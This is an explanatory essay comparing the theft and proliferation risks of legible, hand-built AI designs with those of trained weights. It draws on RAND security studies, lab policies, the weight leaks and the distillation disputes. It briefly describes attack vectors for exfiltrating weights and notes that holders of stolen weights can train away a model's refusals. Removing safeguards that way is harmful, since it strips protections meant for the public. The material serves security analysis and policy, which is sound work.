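# Does making an AI design legible raise the risk of insider theft and proliferation?

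## Legible designs, trained weights and the ways each can spread

A legible design is an AI system whose working parts a person can read, explain and edit, as an engineer can with an ordinary computer program. Most AI today instead stores its abilities in a large file of numbers that a computer can run but nobody can read as an explanation. Some researchers want to build legible systems so that people can check them before use. But readability might help an insider, someone with legitimate access who passes material to people not entitled to it. It might also speed up proliferation, the spread of a capability to more holders through theft, leak, sale, publication or independent discovery.

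The numbers in the file are the system's weights. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes the answer to the next layer. Before training, the weights are random and the output is useless. A training program compares the output with the desired one, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would shrink the error, and moves each weight a little in that direction. It repeats this over an enormous amount of data to produce the finished weights.

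Anyone who has a trained neural network's weights file can read every number in it, but none is labelled with its purpose. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024), founders of the London AI safety company Conjecture, describe neural networks as "grown" rather than "written". They compare a network to the human genome, which laboratories can sequence in full but which remains mostly unintelligible, apart from a few mutations that doctors recognise.

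Researchers sometimes recover the method a neural network has learned. For example, a network can learn modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. It can do this with Fourier transforms, which break signals into waves. Any programmer can follow the one line of ordinary code that does the same job, so even a network that someone has explained may be harder to understand than a program written to be read.

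### Three public proposals

In *From Deep Learning to Constructability*, Gédéon and Segerie (2024) propose replacing training with code review. Their method, developed at the French Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, starts from a plainly coded program. A language model suggests each new feature or correction as a "pull request", a proposed change that others review before it enters the code. Automatic tests, simulations and human reviewers check the change. Because the language model is itself an opaque network, it stays in the laboratory and only the audited program is released. Reviewers would remove dangerous skills from that program before release, and it would not learn afterwards. The first versions would be hybrids, with small networks for narrow jobs.

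The best precedent for legible designs is Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test proposed changes automatically. Between versions 1.0 and 10, before it used any deep learning, its Elo rating rose from 2748 to 3528, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. A player with that large a rating advantage should take roughly 99 percent of the points. A readable program can therefore improve greatly without getting much longer. But chess is a favorable case, because its rules are fixed and every game has a clear result, so developers can score any change by playing enough games. Even so, Stockfish's developers added a neural network in 2020.

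Gédéon and Segerie also point to Eureka and Voyager. In Eureka, a language model writes the short scoring functions that simulated robots learn from, and these have outperformed those written by human experts. Voyager plays the video game Minecraft by writing its own readable routines. Both show that a model can produce useful explicit code, but the code does not replace the model in either case.

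Their own prototype was built to recognise one class of photograph, mostly daisies, from the standard collection ImageNet, a less tidy task than chess. They trained one tiny network to spot petals and another to spot the central disks, combined the two into a flower-head detector that reached 85 percent, and built the full recogniser on top. It was right 76 percent of the time, while a single ordinary network of about the size allowed to each component was right 92 percent of the time. The recogniser therefore made three times as many mistakes, on a test where guessing would get half the answers right. The process was also less automatic than the proposal calls for, because the language models were too unreliable at sorting fragments of images and the researchers had to sort them by hand.

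For larger systems, the case rests on estimates of the work required. Gédéon and Segerie estimate that Google's code took about 0.6 million engineer-years to write, and cite a forecast that the copies of a single model in 2030 could do 1.8 million years of work. Even if that forecast is right, it may not be possible to write general intelligence as plain code. They acknowledge this, and consider whether general, human-like performance needs densely connected networks to be a central crux.

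The two then sought funding for *Investigating constructability as a safer approach to machine-learning* on Manifund, a website where donors back research projects. The project's page is now marked "Not funded" and shows a total of $0. One potential donor liked the direction but thought the project would most likely fail, and saw more promise in splitting one big model into several smaller ones than in plain code. The latest entry on Gédéon's Manifund profile is a 2024 note that the prototype's scripts and data were online.

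Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed a different route, building AI that would play chess well for the same reasons that a strong human player does. The company calls computation that works without anyone knowing why "Magic", and it planned to use as little Magic as possible and record where the rest sits. It modelled this on the programming language Rust, in which programmers must mark any code that escapes the usual safety checks with the word "unsafe". A component could be a neural network or ordinary code, provided that it did what the corresponding step of human reasoning would do and nothing unaccounted for went on in the background. Conjecture admitted that this was a slower path to general AI. It withheld most technical details, citing other developers' race to build the most powerful systems they could.

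A few months later, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed a more commercial version of the idea, with workflows written in language that users can read and edit, and specialised language models used sparingly as parts. Neither text reports an experiment. Conjecture later sought partners for a product, *Tactics*, which it marketed on the ability to review every step of an automated process. In March 2026 Leahy, then chief executive, announced that the Conjecture project was ending and left for ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk from AI.

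Hyperon is the only one of the three visibly still under construction. Ben Goertzel describes its main parts in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*. The Atomspace stores knowledge as a graph of labelled, weighted links. A logic module, Probabilistic Logic Networks, draws uncertain conclusions from that knowledge using rules written in a language called MeTTa. A person could in principle read the facts and the rules. But at any moment the system could take any of a vast number of reasoning steps, and Goertzel considers choosing the next one the hardest part of the project. No rule or formula can make that choice, so it "has to be learned". The system reasons slowly and badly at first, extracts patterns from whatever worked, and uses them to guide the next round. The most valuable part of this readable design would therefore be learned by the system rather than written by a person.

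Goertzel reports that the logic module already helps the team's OmegaClaw software agents reason and that it interprets biological data in a product from the company Rejuve.Bio. He says the software for running Hyperon across many computers is still being debugged. He is describing his own system and gives no measurements. The work is nearly all open source, but Goertzel plans to make the learned control hard to copy.

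No legible system matches today's most capable AI models, and none of the three proposals has come close. The question about theft is therefore partly about what would happen if somebody built a powerful legible AI, and partly about the readable material that AI companies already hold.

### How much of a general system could be readable

Present-day AI systems contain a good deal of legible code, and only the learned contents of their weights are opaque. A harness, which is an ordinary, readable program, gives the model its tools, instructions and memory. Programmers also wrote the training code and the program that runs the finished weights, and they can read both.

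Critics of legible AI expect a hand-built general system to be nearly as hard to understand as a trained one, because the world itself is complicated. A reader commenting on the forum essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* asks whether the source code would contain the fact that tires are usually black. If so, it must also contain millions of other such facts, and it becomes hopelessly tangled. Otherwise, the code must define a process for learning these facts, and the learning process behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was already simple and legible. Other critics compare an image recogniser of 100 million weights with one made of five million lines of Python containing a million meaningless variable names. The Python version is only somewhat easier to study. On this view, a system would remain inscrutable even if its unlabelled learned values were cut from a trillion to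 a billion.

The essay itself makes a stronger claim, that a short and elegant learning program will become unreadable as it learns. One argument for this is a theorem by the AI researcher Shane Legg that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. Complexity here means roughly the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence. Another argument is that perfectly compressed information looks like noise, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. If learning is a kind of compression, a very good learner should come to look like noise from outside.

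The essay presents this as intuitive speculation, and Legg's theorem supports it only in part. The theorem limits how small a good predictor can be, but a large one could still have labelled parts, just as an encyclopedia is long but readable. Defenders of legible design add that code has a discrete structure, so an engineer can prove things about it or rewrite it step by step into a clearer form that behaves identically. Both are much harder with a neural network. Nobody has tried this on anything like a general AI. The daisy recogniser also gives a small reason for caution. In the discussion on Manifund, Gédéon reported that a later network could adapt to an earlier component that had learned the wrong task, so good overall accuracy did not guarantee that the part labelled "petal" was detecting petals.

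If the critics are even partly right, a powerful legible AI would consist of a readable program and a large store of learned information, so someone who took only the program would have only part of the system.

### Four properties and three harms

Arguments about stolen designs often fail to distinguish four properties. A design is readable if a person can follow what its parts do, compact if it is small, complete if someone who obtains it needs nothing else, and ready to run if it works without further building. The chess engine Stockfish had all four before 2020, which is one reason it is a poor guide to other AI systems.

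| What someone might take | Readable | Compact | Complete | Ready to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | No | No: about two terabytes for a trillion weights at two bytes each | Nearly: they need a standard program and powerful hardware | Yes, with those |
| Harness | Yes | Yes | No: it needs a model | Only with a model attached |
| Training code | Yes | Yes | No: it needs data, computing power and know-how | No: the training is still to do |
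| Stockfish before 2020 | Yes | Yes: about 14,000 lines | Yes | Yes, once compiled |
| A general AI in plain code (hypothetical) | In principle | Doubtful: Gédéon and Segerie's yardstick is macOS, at 100 million lines | Only if it needs no large learned store | Yes, if complete |

Completeness depends on what people know as well as on files. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone can write down and pass on. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice or contact with others, and that they have not written down or cannot. Leahy and Alfour retell a former employee's account of the Oracle database, which has millions of lines of code and thousands of settings that affect one another in undocumented ways. After each change, the engineers run millions of tests and then adjust settings until the failures stop. A newcomer with a copy could read all of the code but would still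 lack most of what it takes to change it safely. Leahy and Alfour argue that understanding a system makes it easier "to transmit and teach". In these terms, a legible design is an attempt to turn tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge.

Copying and reimplementation are two of the three harms that could follow a theft or a leak. Copying means obtaining the system itself and running it. This depends mainly on whether the copy is complete and ready to run, and being able to read it adds little. Reimplementation means writing a new working system from the description or code of an existing one, and readability matters most here. The new version can differ from the original, run on other machines or leave out its restrictions, and recovering the stolen file does not undo it.

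Misuse, the use of a working system for harm, doesn't require theft, since a paying customer can do it. None of the three proposals rules it out. Conjecture stated in a footnote that Cognitive Emulation was no solution to misuse, and expected that if it succeeded, the main danger would shift from AI that acts against people's intentions to people who use it badly. Gédéon and Segerie list a code leak among their plan's risks. Goertzel, who uses "forking" to mean copying part of a system and taking it in a new direction, writes that "non-forkability is not non-abusability", because a group entitled to use a system that nobody can copy may still ask it a harmful question and get a harmful answer.

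## The case that a legible design is easier to steal and spread

An engineer who understands why a program works can remember its main ideas, explain them to someone else and write a new version without the original file. Nobody can do this with a trillion unlabelled weights. Someone who has read a legible design can also take only the important part, whereas stealing a neural network's abilities requires taking the whole file, because even its developers rarely know which weights matter.

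The history of science offers some support for this. In *2018 update our new research directions*, Soares (2018) describes how Michael Faraday worked out much of electromagnetism by intuition, but could pass it on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read them and put their content into three lines of mathematics, which other physicists could learn accurately and build on. Nate Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people. He told the story in praise of clear theories, but their clarity also makes them easier for rivals to learn.

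A reader can alter a legible design as well as copy it. Gédéon and Segerie list a code leak as a risk of their plan because a powerful system would still be dangerous in the hands of bad actors, even if it were transparent. If code is clear enough for a reviewer to find and delete a dangerous skill, someone else may be able to put one back.

### How compact ideas leak

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, is the most detailed study of how AI know-how might leak. It examines algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. The term covers both an idea and the code that implements it. It includes harnesses but not weights or raw data.

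The researchers consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. The experts judged which attacks an adversary of a given strength could carry out, and which defences would stop them. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and searched the literature for documented cases of espionage. Their conclusions are therefore mostly informed opinion rather than a count of real thefts. Most participants specialised in security, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise.

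The resulting catalogue contains 44 attack vectors, meaning ways in which an adversary might obtain an insight. RAND had already identified 38 of them in an earlier study of weights. The other six are specific to insights:

- conversation with someone who hides their reason for asking
- former employees, who take their knowledge with them
- watching or listening from outside a building
- hidden cameras or microphones inside it
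- reading over someone's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a company's own model later leaks its secrets

An insight can leak through anyone who sees, hears or remembers it. Weights are far too large to pass on in a conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and RAND recommends keeping them on central servers and off employees' laptops. Companies cannot isolate insights in the same way, because researchers have to discuss them and write them down to use them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that former employees may not realise that something they know is a secret.

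The experts at the workshop ranked human sources as the top threat, including staff who accidentally reveal something at a conference or social event. They also considered former employees a risk at every level of adversary, down to a lone amateur with several days and $1,000 to spend.

RAND uses four properties to describe how exposed an insight is. Size is how much information it contains, and access is how many people need it for their work. Medium is the form it takes, such as code, a slide or a memory. Observability is how much an outsider can work out about the insight from the product's behaviour.

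Access to a legible design is hard to restrict, because people want legible AI so that they can check it, and developers must therefore show it to reviewers and perhaps to outside auditors and regulators. The medium also makes theft easier, since a design that people can explain will tend to exist in documents, presentations and the memories of everyone who has studied it. Legibility may not change observability much, because a customer who sees only a program's answers learns little about its code, however clear that code is.

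Insights range from a trick that takes a few sentences to explain to a training system that takes tens of thousands of lines of code. RAND considers smaller insights harder to protect, other things being equal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. Valuable insights, including some of the most important, are often compact. The main example they give is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Workshop participants said an idea like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

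RAND did not study hand-built AI, and it takes no position on which insights companies should keep secret. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that no one person holds all of it. The transformer is also weak evidence that legibility is to blame, because it is a short, readable idea for building systems that nobody can read. Companies that train neural networks already have secrets that someone could explain in a conversation. With a legible design, developers could also explain how the finished system works.

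### Legible does not mean small

Whether anyone could steal a finished system by memorizing it depends on its length. The sizes below assume one byte per weight, 40 bytes per line of code and 3,000 characters per page of text. The earlier table allowed two bytes per weight, but developers often store weights less precisely to save space.

| Item | Length | Approximate size | Fraction of the weights' size |
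|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | 1 trillion weights | 1 TB | 1 |
| A general AI in plain code (hypothetical) | 100 million lines | 4 GB | 1/250 |
| A commercial harness whose code leaked | 512,000 lines | 20 MB | 1/50,000 |
| Stockfish before 2020 | 14,000 lines | 0.6 MB | 1/1,800,000 |
| A one-page idea | 3,000 characters | 3 KB | 1/330,000,000 |

All of the readable items are much smaller than the weights, so they would be faster to copy as files. Over a connection that sends 100 million bits a second, the weights would take about 22 hours to copy and the 100-million-line program a little over five minutes. A company watching for unusual traffic would have much less time to notice the program being copied out.

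The differences among the readable items matter more when someone passes on a design in conversation or from memory. A person could read the one-page idea aloud in three or four minutes. At one line every three seconds, reading Stockfish aloud would take about 12 hours, the harness 18 days without a break, and the general AI more than nine years. Gédéon and Segerie calculate that someone who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years would know 10 million concepts, or 100 million lines of code at ten lines per concept. They meant this to suggest that such a program is not impossibly large, but it is still far more than any employee could memorise.

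A legible design can be so large that a thief could steal it only by copying the files, as with weights. RAND likewise treats large and complicated innovations as harder to steal than simple ones. The worry about legibility is strongest for a compact design, in which a short program or a single idea provides most of the ability. It is much weaker when the ability comes from millions of separate facts and rules, because no summary could contain them.

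In an intermediate case, a long program may depend on a short central idea, such as a rule for deciding what to think about next. An insider could pass on only the idea, leaving the recipient to write millions of lines of code. That used to be a serious obstacle, but a recipient with access to a good enough language model could have it write most of the program, as Gédéon and Segerie propose.

### When computing power no longer keeps others out

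A stolen insight can improve many models, not just the one contained in a stolen weights file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Someone who had learned the technique before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have improved every large language model they later trained. The same would apply to a good legible component, which an engineer could copy from one system into another.

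Most insights are of limited use to a recipient without chips, data and skilled engineers. Techniques that improve a model after its main training take fewer resources to apply, and RAND warns that small teams or even individuals could use them to strengthen models that are already public. With a design that needed hardly any training, a recipient could even build the whole system without a large computing cluster.

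This would undermine one of the main proposals for controlling AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, drafts a treaty that would halt work towards superhuman AI until developers can do it safely. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would work mainly by controlling hardware, because software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons and a handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require monitoring of those above 10^22. Governments would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored site.

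If people or language models wrote an AI directly as code, inspectors would have no training run to count. If the program also ran well on ordinary computers, its users would not need a cluster large enough to attract attention.

Better algorithms already weaken limits of this kind, though more gradually. RAND cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a result that takes 10^25 operations today would take 10^24, the treaty's limit, in a little over two years.

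MIRI therefore wants to restrict hardware and some research, including research on training methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems". One precedent it cites is the American "born secret" doctrine, which treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, whoever thinks of it. The restriction on training methods would not cover a design that needed no training, so governments would have to rely on the broader restriction in MIRI's draft on research that moves general AI towards superintelligence.

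Nobody yet has the facts to say how much of this applies to legible AI. Running the language model in Gédéon and Segerie's method would take a great deal of computing power, but only for the original developer. Someone who obtained the finished program could skip that step, just as someone who steals a neural network's weights can skip the training. But someone with only an idea would have to pay for a training run to build a neural network, whereas they could build a hand-written program by writing the code.

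Gédéon and Segerie also list among their plan's risks that plain code might occasionally be extraordinarily fast or able to learn from very little data, although they do not expect the plan to produce anything more powerful than neural networks. If the critics of legible AI are right about how much a general system must learn, anyone who copied a legible design would still need data and computing power. For instance, someone who rebuilt the readable parts of Goertzel's Hyperon would still have to let the copy learn which reasoning steps to take.

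### Developers who have acted on the worry

In 2018, MIRI began withholding most of its research, including some aimed at legible AI. Soares wrote that its researchers were looking for new foundations for AI, "designed for transparency" from the start, as an alternative to how developers train neural networks. Under the policy, which MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default", results would stay inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit.

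The main reason was that MIRI could not predict which of its ideas would help others build more powerful AI. Soares explained this with two examples from mathematics. In interval arithmetic, a computer calculates an upper and a lower limit for each result, so users know how large the error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. By contrast, researchers relied on probability theory when they were discovering how to make image recognisers, even though a programmer can build one without thinking much about the theory.

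If a theory of safe AI turned out to resemble interval arithmetic, MIRI would want to publish it as widely as possible. If it resembled probability theory, publication might also speed up dangerous work, perhaps years later and in unforeseen ways. Soares thought this possibility called for long delays before release. He also reported that MIRI's researchers thought more freely in closed meetings, where they did not have to consider how outsiders might use each idea. He accepted that secrecy would make it harder to work with outside researchers studying the same problems, and called this "a real cost".

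In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said MIRI's decision to keep most of its research private was useful, if only because it would generate data on the consequences. The decision has produced little evidence about theft or proliferation. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the project to develop transparent foundations had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and he did not mention secrecy as a possible cause. MIRI was still keeping most of its research private by default then, and in January 2024 it made policy and communications its main focus. Because the transparent foundations never worked, nobody can tell whether the policy would have stopped a successful design from spreading.

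Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers what the company calls infohazards, meaning information that would help others build general AI sooner. Conjecture classed each project as secret, private or public. Staff could share a secret project only with named individuals, a private one only with certain groups, and a public one with anyone. New technical work that might conceivably make AI more capable would start as secret.

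Conjecture's examples of infohazards go well beyond code. They include a theory that could lead to faster training, and even the company's own interest in a technique someone else had already published, because that interest might draw attention to the technique. Conjecture found ideas "very hard to keep track of and make secret", so it preferred to apply secrecy to whole projects and collections of code. Where possible, staff were to share secrets aloud rather than in writing. This leaves fewer documents that can leak, but it works only because the ideas are simple enough to explain in conversation, which also makes them hard to contain.

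A calculation in the policy applies to legible designs. Suppose that 30 people know a company's secrets and that each has a 99 percent chance of keeping them all. The chance that all 30 do so is 74 percent (0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times). It falls to 21 percent if each person is 95 percent reliable and to 4 percent at 90 percent. If a company showed a legible design to 100 reviewers who were each 99 percent reliable, the chance of no leak would be only 37 percent. These percentages are illustrative, and they assume that one person's behaviour does not affect another's. The calculation also counts any leak as a failure, even though a reviewer who had read only a small part of a large program could not reveal much.

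Conjecture reviewed its Cognitive Emulation proposal under this policy, then published a version without most of the technical details. This is probably the clearest case of people who favour legible designs treating them as potentially dangerous to share. But Conjecture's stated reason was the race among developers. The policy dealt mainly with accidental leaks, and Conjecture left protection against spies to later measures.

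In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that American AI companies needed to protect their algorithmic secrets from espionage even more urgently than their weights. He reasoned that the weights of that year's models would soon be out of date, but the companies were already developing the methods behind much more powerful systems. He wrote that thousands of employees had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. Like RAND, he was discussing methods for building neural networks rather than hand-built AI.

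Aschenbrenner nevertheless believed that companies could defend such secrets, because probably only dozens of people at each one needed to know the details of a given breakthrough. He compared AI companies with trading firms that use mathematical models. Several people had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor would wipe out their firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets. But a trading firm can restrict its methods to the few employees who use them, whereas the developers of a legible AI would want other people to read it.

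## The case that trained weights are the worse thing to lose

Someone who steals a model's weights can use them without understanding them. The thief loads the file onto suitable computers, runs a standard program and starts asking questions. The answers are just as good whether or not anyone can explain how the weights produce them. On this view, a company should worry most about insiders who can access the weights, because they can give away a working system and not just know-how.

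The public debate about protecting weights largely starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) published two years before its study of algorithmic insights. RAND put weights first partly because they combine the computing power, data and improvements in technique that make a model expensive. It cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). At that price, a thief could generate about 12 trillion words for what it cost to train GPT-4.

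The thief would also need the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that the weights fit into. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the file.

The other requirement is hardware, and a small group could afford enough of it. A trillion weights at one byte each would fit in the memory of 13 Nvidia H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes apiece. That is below the 16-chip threshold for monitoring in MIRI's draft treaty. Limits on computing power might therefore stop a group from training a leading model but not from running a stolen one, at least for a few users at a time.

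### Changing a model without reading it

Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, gave a further reason in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). An AI company can monitor what its customers ask, but not a copy that someone else is running. Companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests, and whoever holds the weights can remove those refusals with further training. Nevo concluded that almost nothing would stop a thief from abusing the model.

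Someone who holds an opaque model can change its behaviour by training it instead of editing it. This weakens the argument that legible designs are riskier because someone who can read them could restore a dangerous skill that reviewers had deleted. Opacity does make some changes harder, such as moving a single ability into another system.

Luisa Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights would soon lose their value as companies released better models. Nevo thought this depended on the thief's purpose. A newer model would make the stolen one less useful to a country trying to compete economically, although the theft might still save years of work. Someone planning an atrocity would only need the stolen model to be capable of helping, however good its successors were.

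None of this would make a complete legible AI safer to lose, because a thief could also run it without reading it. The case that trained weights are worse to lose is therefore strongest when the alternative is an idea, a harness or an unfinished design. When both systems are complete, the thief gets a working system either way, and the comparison depends on how much extra harm readability adds.

### A working model now or better models later

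Brass-Gershovich and colleagues draw a similar contrast. Stolen weights provide "immediate, deployable capability", while a stolen insight can improve one model after another, so they consider some insights in some respects more strategically valuable than any single model. But a recipient without the means to use an insight may only be able to sell it to someone better equipped.

Which loss is worse therefore depends on who gets the stolen material. A criminal group with a few servers could do far more with a finished model than with a better way of training one. A government or a rival company that already trains large models might prefer the training method, particularly if its own models were only slightly behind.

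Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, so a thief may get both a working model and part of the knowledge needed to build the next one. Someone who steals an idea doesn't get a model with it, which is another reason to protect weights first. It is less clear how much the weights reveal. Nevo said that a thief could not always work out even the full architecture, and the file is unlikely to show how the developers chose their data or which experiments failed.

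Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a company might reasonably protect its weights much more heavily than its insights if it thought the weights were the more likely target. They offer this as an example and do not recommend it as a general rule.

### How well a company can guard its weights

One reply is that companies can confine weights to a few guarded servers, which they can't do with ideas. RAND's second reason for starting with weights was that they are easier to defend than the alternatives, partly because most people who work with them never need to read the whole file.

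That is a good reason to spend money on guarding weights, but it doesn't show that losing them would do the most harm. The other side could even use it as an argument, because a less damaging loss can be the greater risk if it is much more likely.

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 employees of leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. It identified 38 attack vectors in nine categories, ranging from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them. The experts judged how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, and RAND defined a security level to match each class.

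| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of the added protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Records of who has used sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers and off laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and disgruntled employees | Staff use weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
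| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights isolated from all outside networks, except those serving customers |

The scheme covers insiders only from SL3, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company that has reached SL2. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the last two. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any defence would seriously hinder a top state.

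They also disagreed about how many employees should be able to read the weights. Some insisted on no more than a few dozen. Using the same kind of calculation as Conjecture, Nevo found that if a company is 98 percent confident in each of 50 employees, the chance that none of them steals the weights is only 36 percent.

But a company can give most of those 50 people software that lets them use and test the model without copying the weights, and it has no similar remedy for ideas.

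RAND assumed that weight files of several terabytes would be easier to monitor, but Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that size is a weaker barrier than defenders had assumed. They tested only small public models and estimated the effect for a leading one.

### What one company has promised

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, sets out how it intends to manage catastrophic risks in its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which it has revised repeatedly. Under the policy, the company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without protections that would keep the risk acceptably low.

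In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for its ASL-3 Security Standard, which would apply to more dangerous models than it then had. Nobody would have permanent, high-level access to the weights. To get temporary access, an employee would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and confirm their identity with a physical device. Researchers would get tools that did not require direct access. The company also planned to leave fake weights on its systems to expose intruders.

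But in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed which insiders the standard required it to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised, though it still covered ordinary disgruntled employees. Anthropic called the revision minor, but the insiders it excluded include some of those most likely to succeed at theft.

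Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's older policy specified the protections required at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause development if they were not in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version refers to RAND's SL4 and that security must now protect against insiders. He also writes that the company recommends that the whole industry guard against everyone up to and including the chief executive.

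That is a much more demanding ambition than the one from May 2025. But outsiders can't tell from a published policy how well a company's defences would hold against an employee who knows them, and other companies may have made stronger or weaker promises.

### Weights that have already spread

RAND wrote in 2024 that there had been at least one irreversible leak, "and arguably two", of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The clear case was Meta's language model LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta began offering the model's weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them online for anyone to download. Within days, a volunteer programmer had written free software that could run the smallest version on a laptop.

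In the doubtful case, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and blamed an employee of an early-access customer.

In both cases, the people who downloaded the model could use it without learning how Meta or Mistral had trained it, and neither company could recall the copies. But these leaks are poor evidence about how easily weights can be stolen from guarded servers, because both companies had already sent their weights to outsiders. They better illustrate the danger of widening access. A company that shares a legible design with many reviewers faces the same danger, because it gives insider access to people it has never employed.

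No leading AI company appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of weights it was keeping to itself. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company might also fail to notice a theft, since the original file would still be there.

The harm from a theft would also depend on what was already available. RAND points out that once a developer has publicly released a model's weights, guarding particular copies no longer has any value. A stolen model matters most while it can do something dangerous that no open-weight model can.

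### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, developers send a strong model many questions or tasks and train a weaker model on its answers. The second model learns to give similar answers, although its weights are different. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. RAND's 2024 study includes distillation among the 38 attack vectors because a competitor can do it too.

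In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mainly sought Claude's skill in coding, reasoning and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

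OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee that month, the law and policy journal Just Security reported. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distillation let foreign developers release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

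In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named, and alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' AI development and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

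China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as groundless and without legal basis. It called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate in itself, but objects that the Chinese companies broke its terms of service and its ban on access from China.

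A second dispute is about how much of the Chinese models' performance comes from distillation. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for American claims about Moonshot's new model, and that some credited its technical innovations. The September advisory went further than those claims, alleging that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But a record of the questions a company asked doesn't measure how much its model improved, and no independent measurement seems to be public.

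The volume of data suggests that distillation can't account for everything these models learned. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion. Brown and colleagues put the training data for Alibaba's older Qwen2 models at 7 trillion tokens, more than 400 times as much. Distillation may still have contributed a lot, because a small amount of well-chosen data can teach valuable skills. But Brown and colleagues also note that models distilled from answers alone typically perform significantly worse than the originals.

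Distillation is therefore a weaker form of copying than stealing weights. The copier needs a reasonably good model to start from, enough chips to train it and many of the original model's answers in each area that matters. Anthropic, which has long supported export controls, argues from this need for chips that the controls still work. Someone who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities at once, including any the company has never offered to customers.

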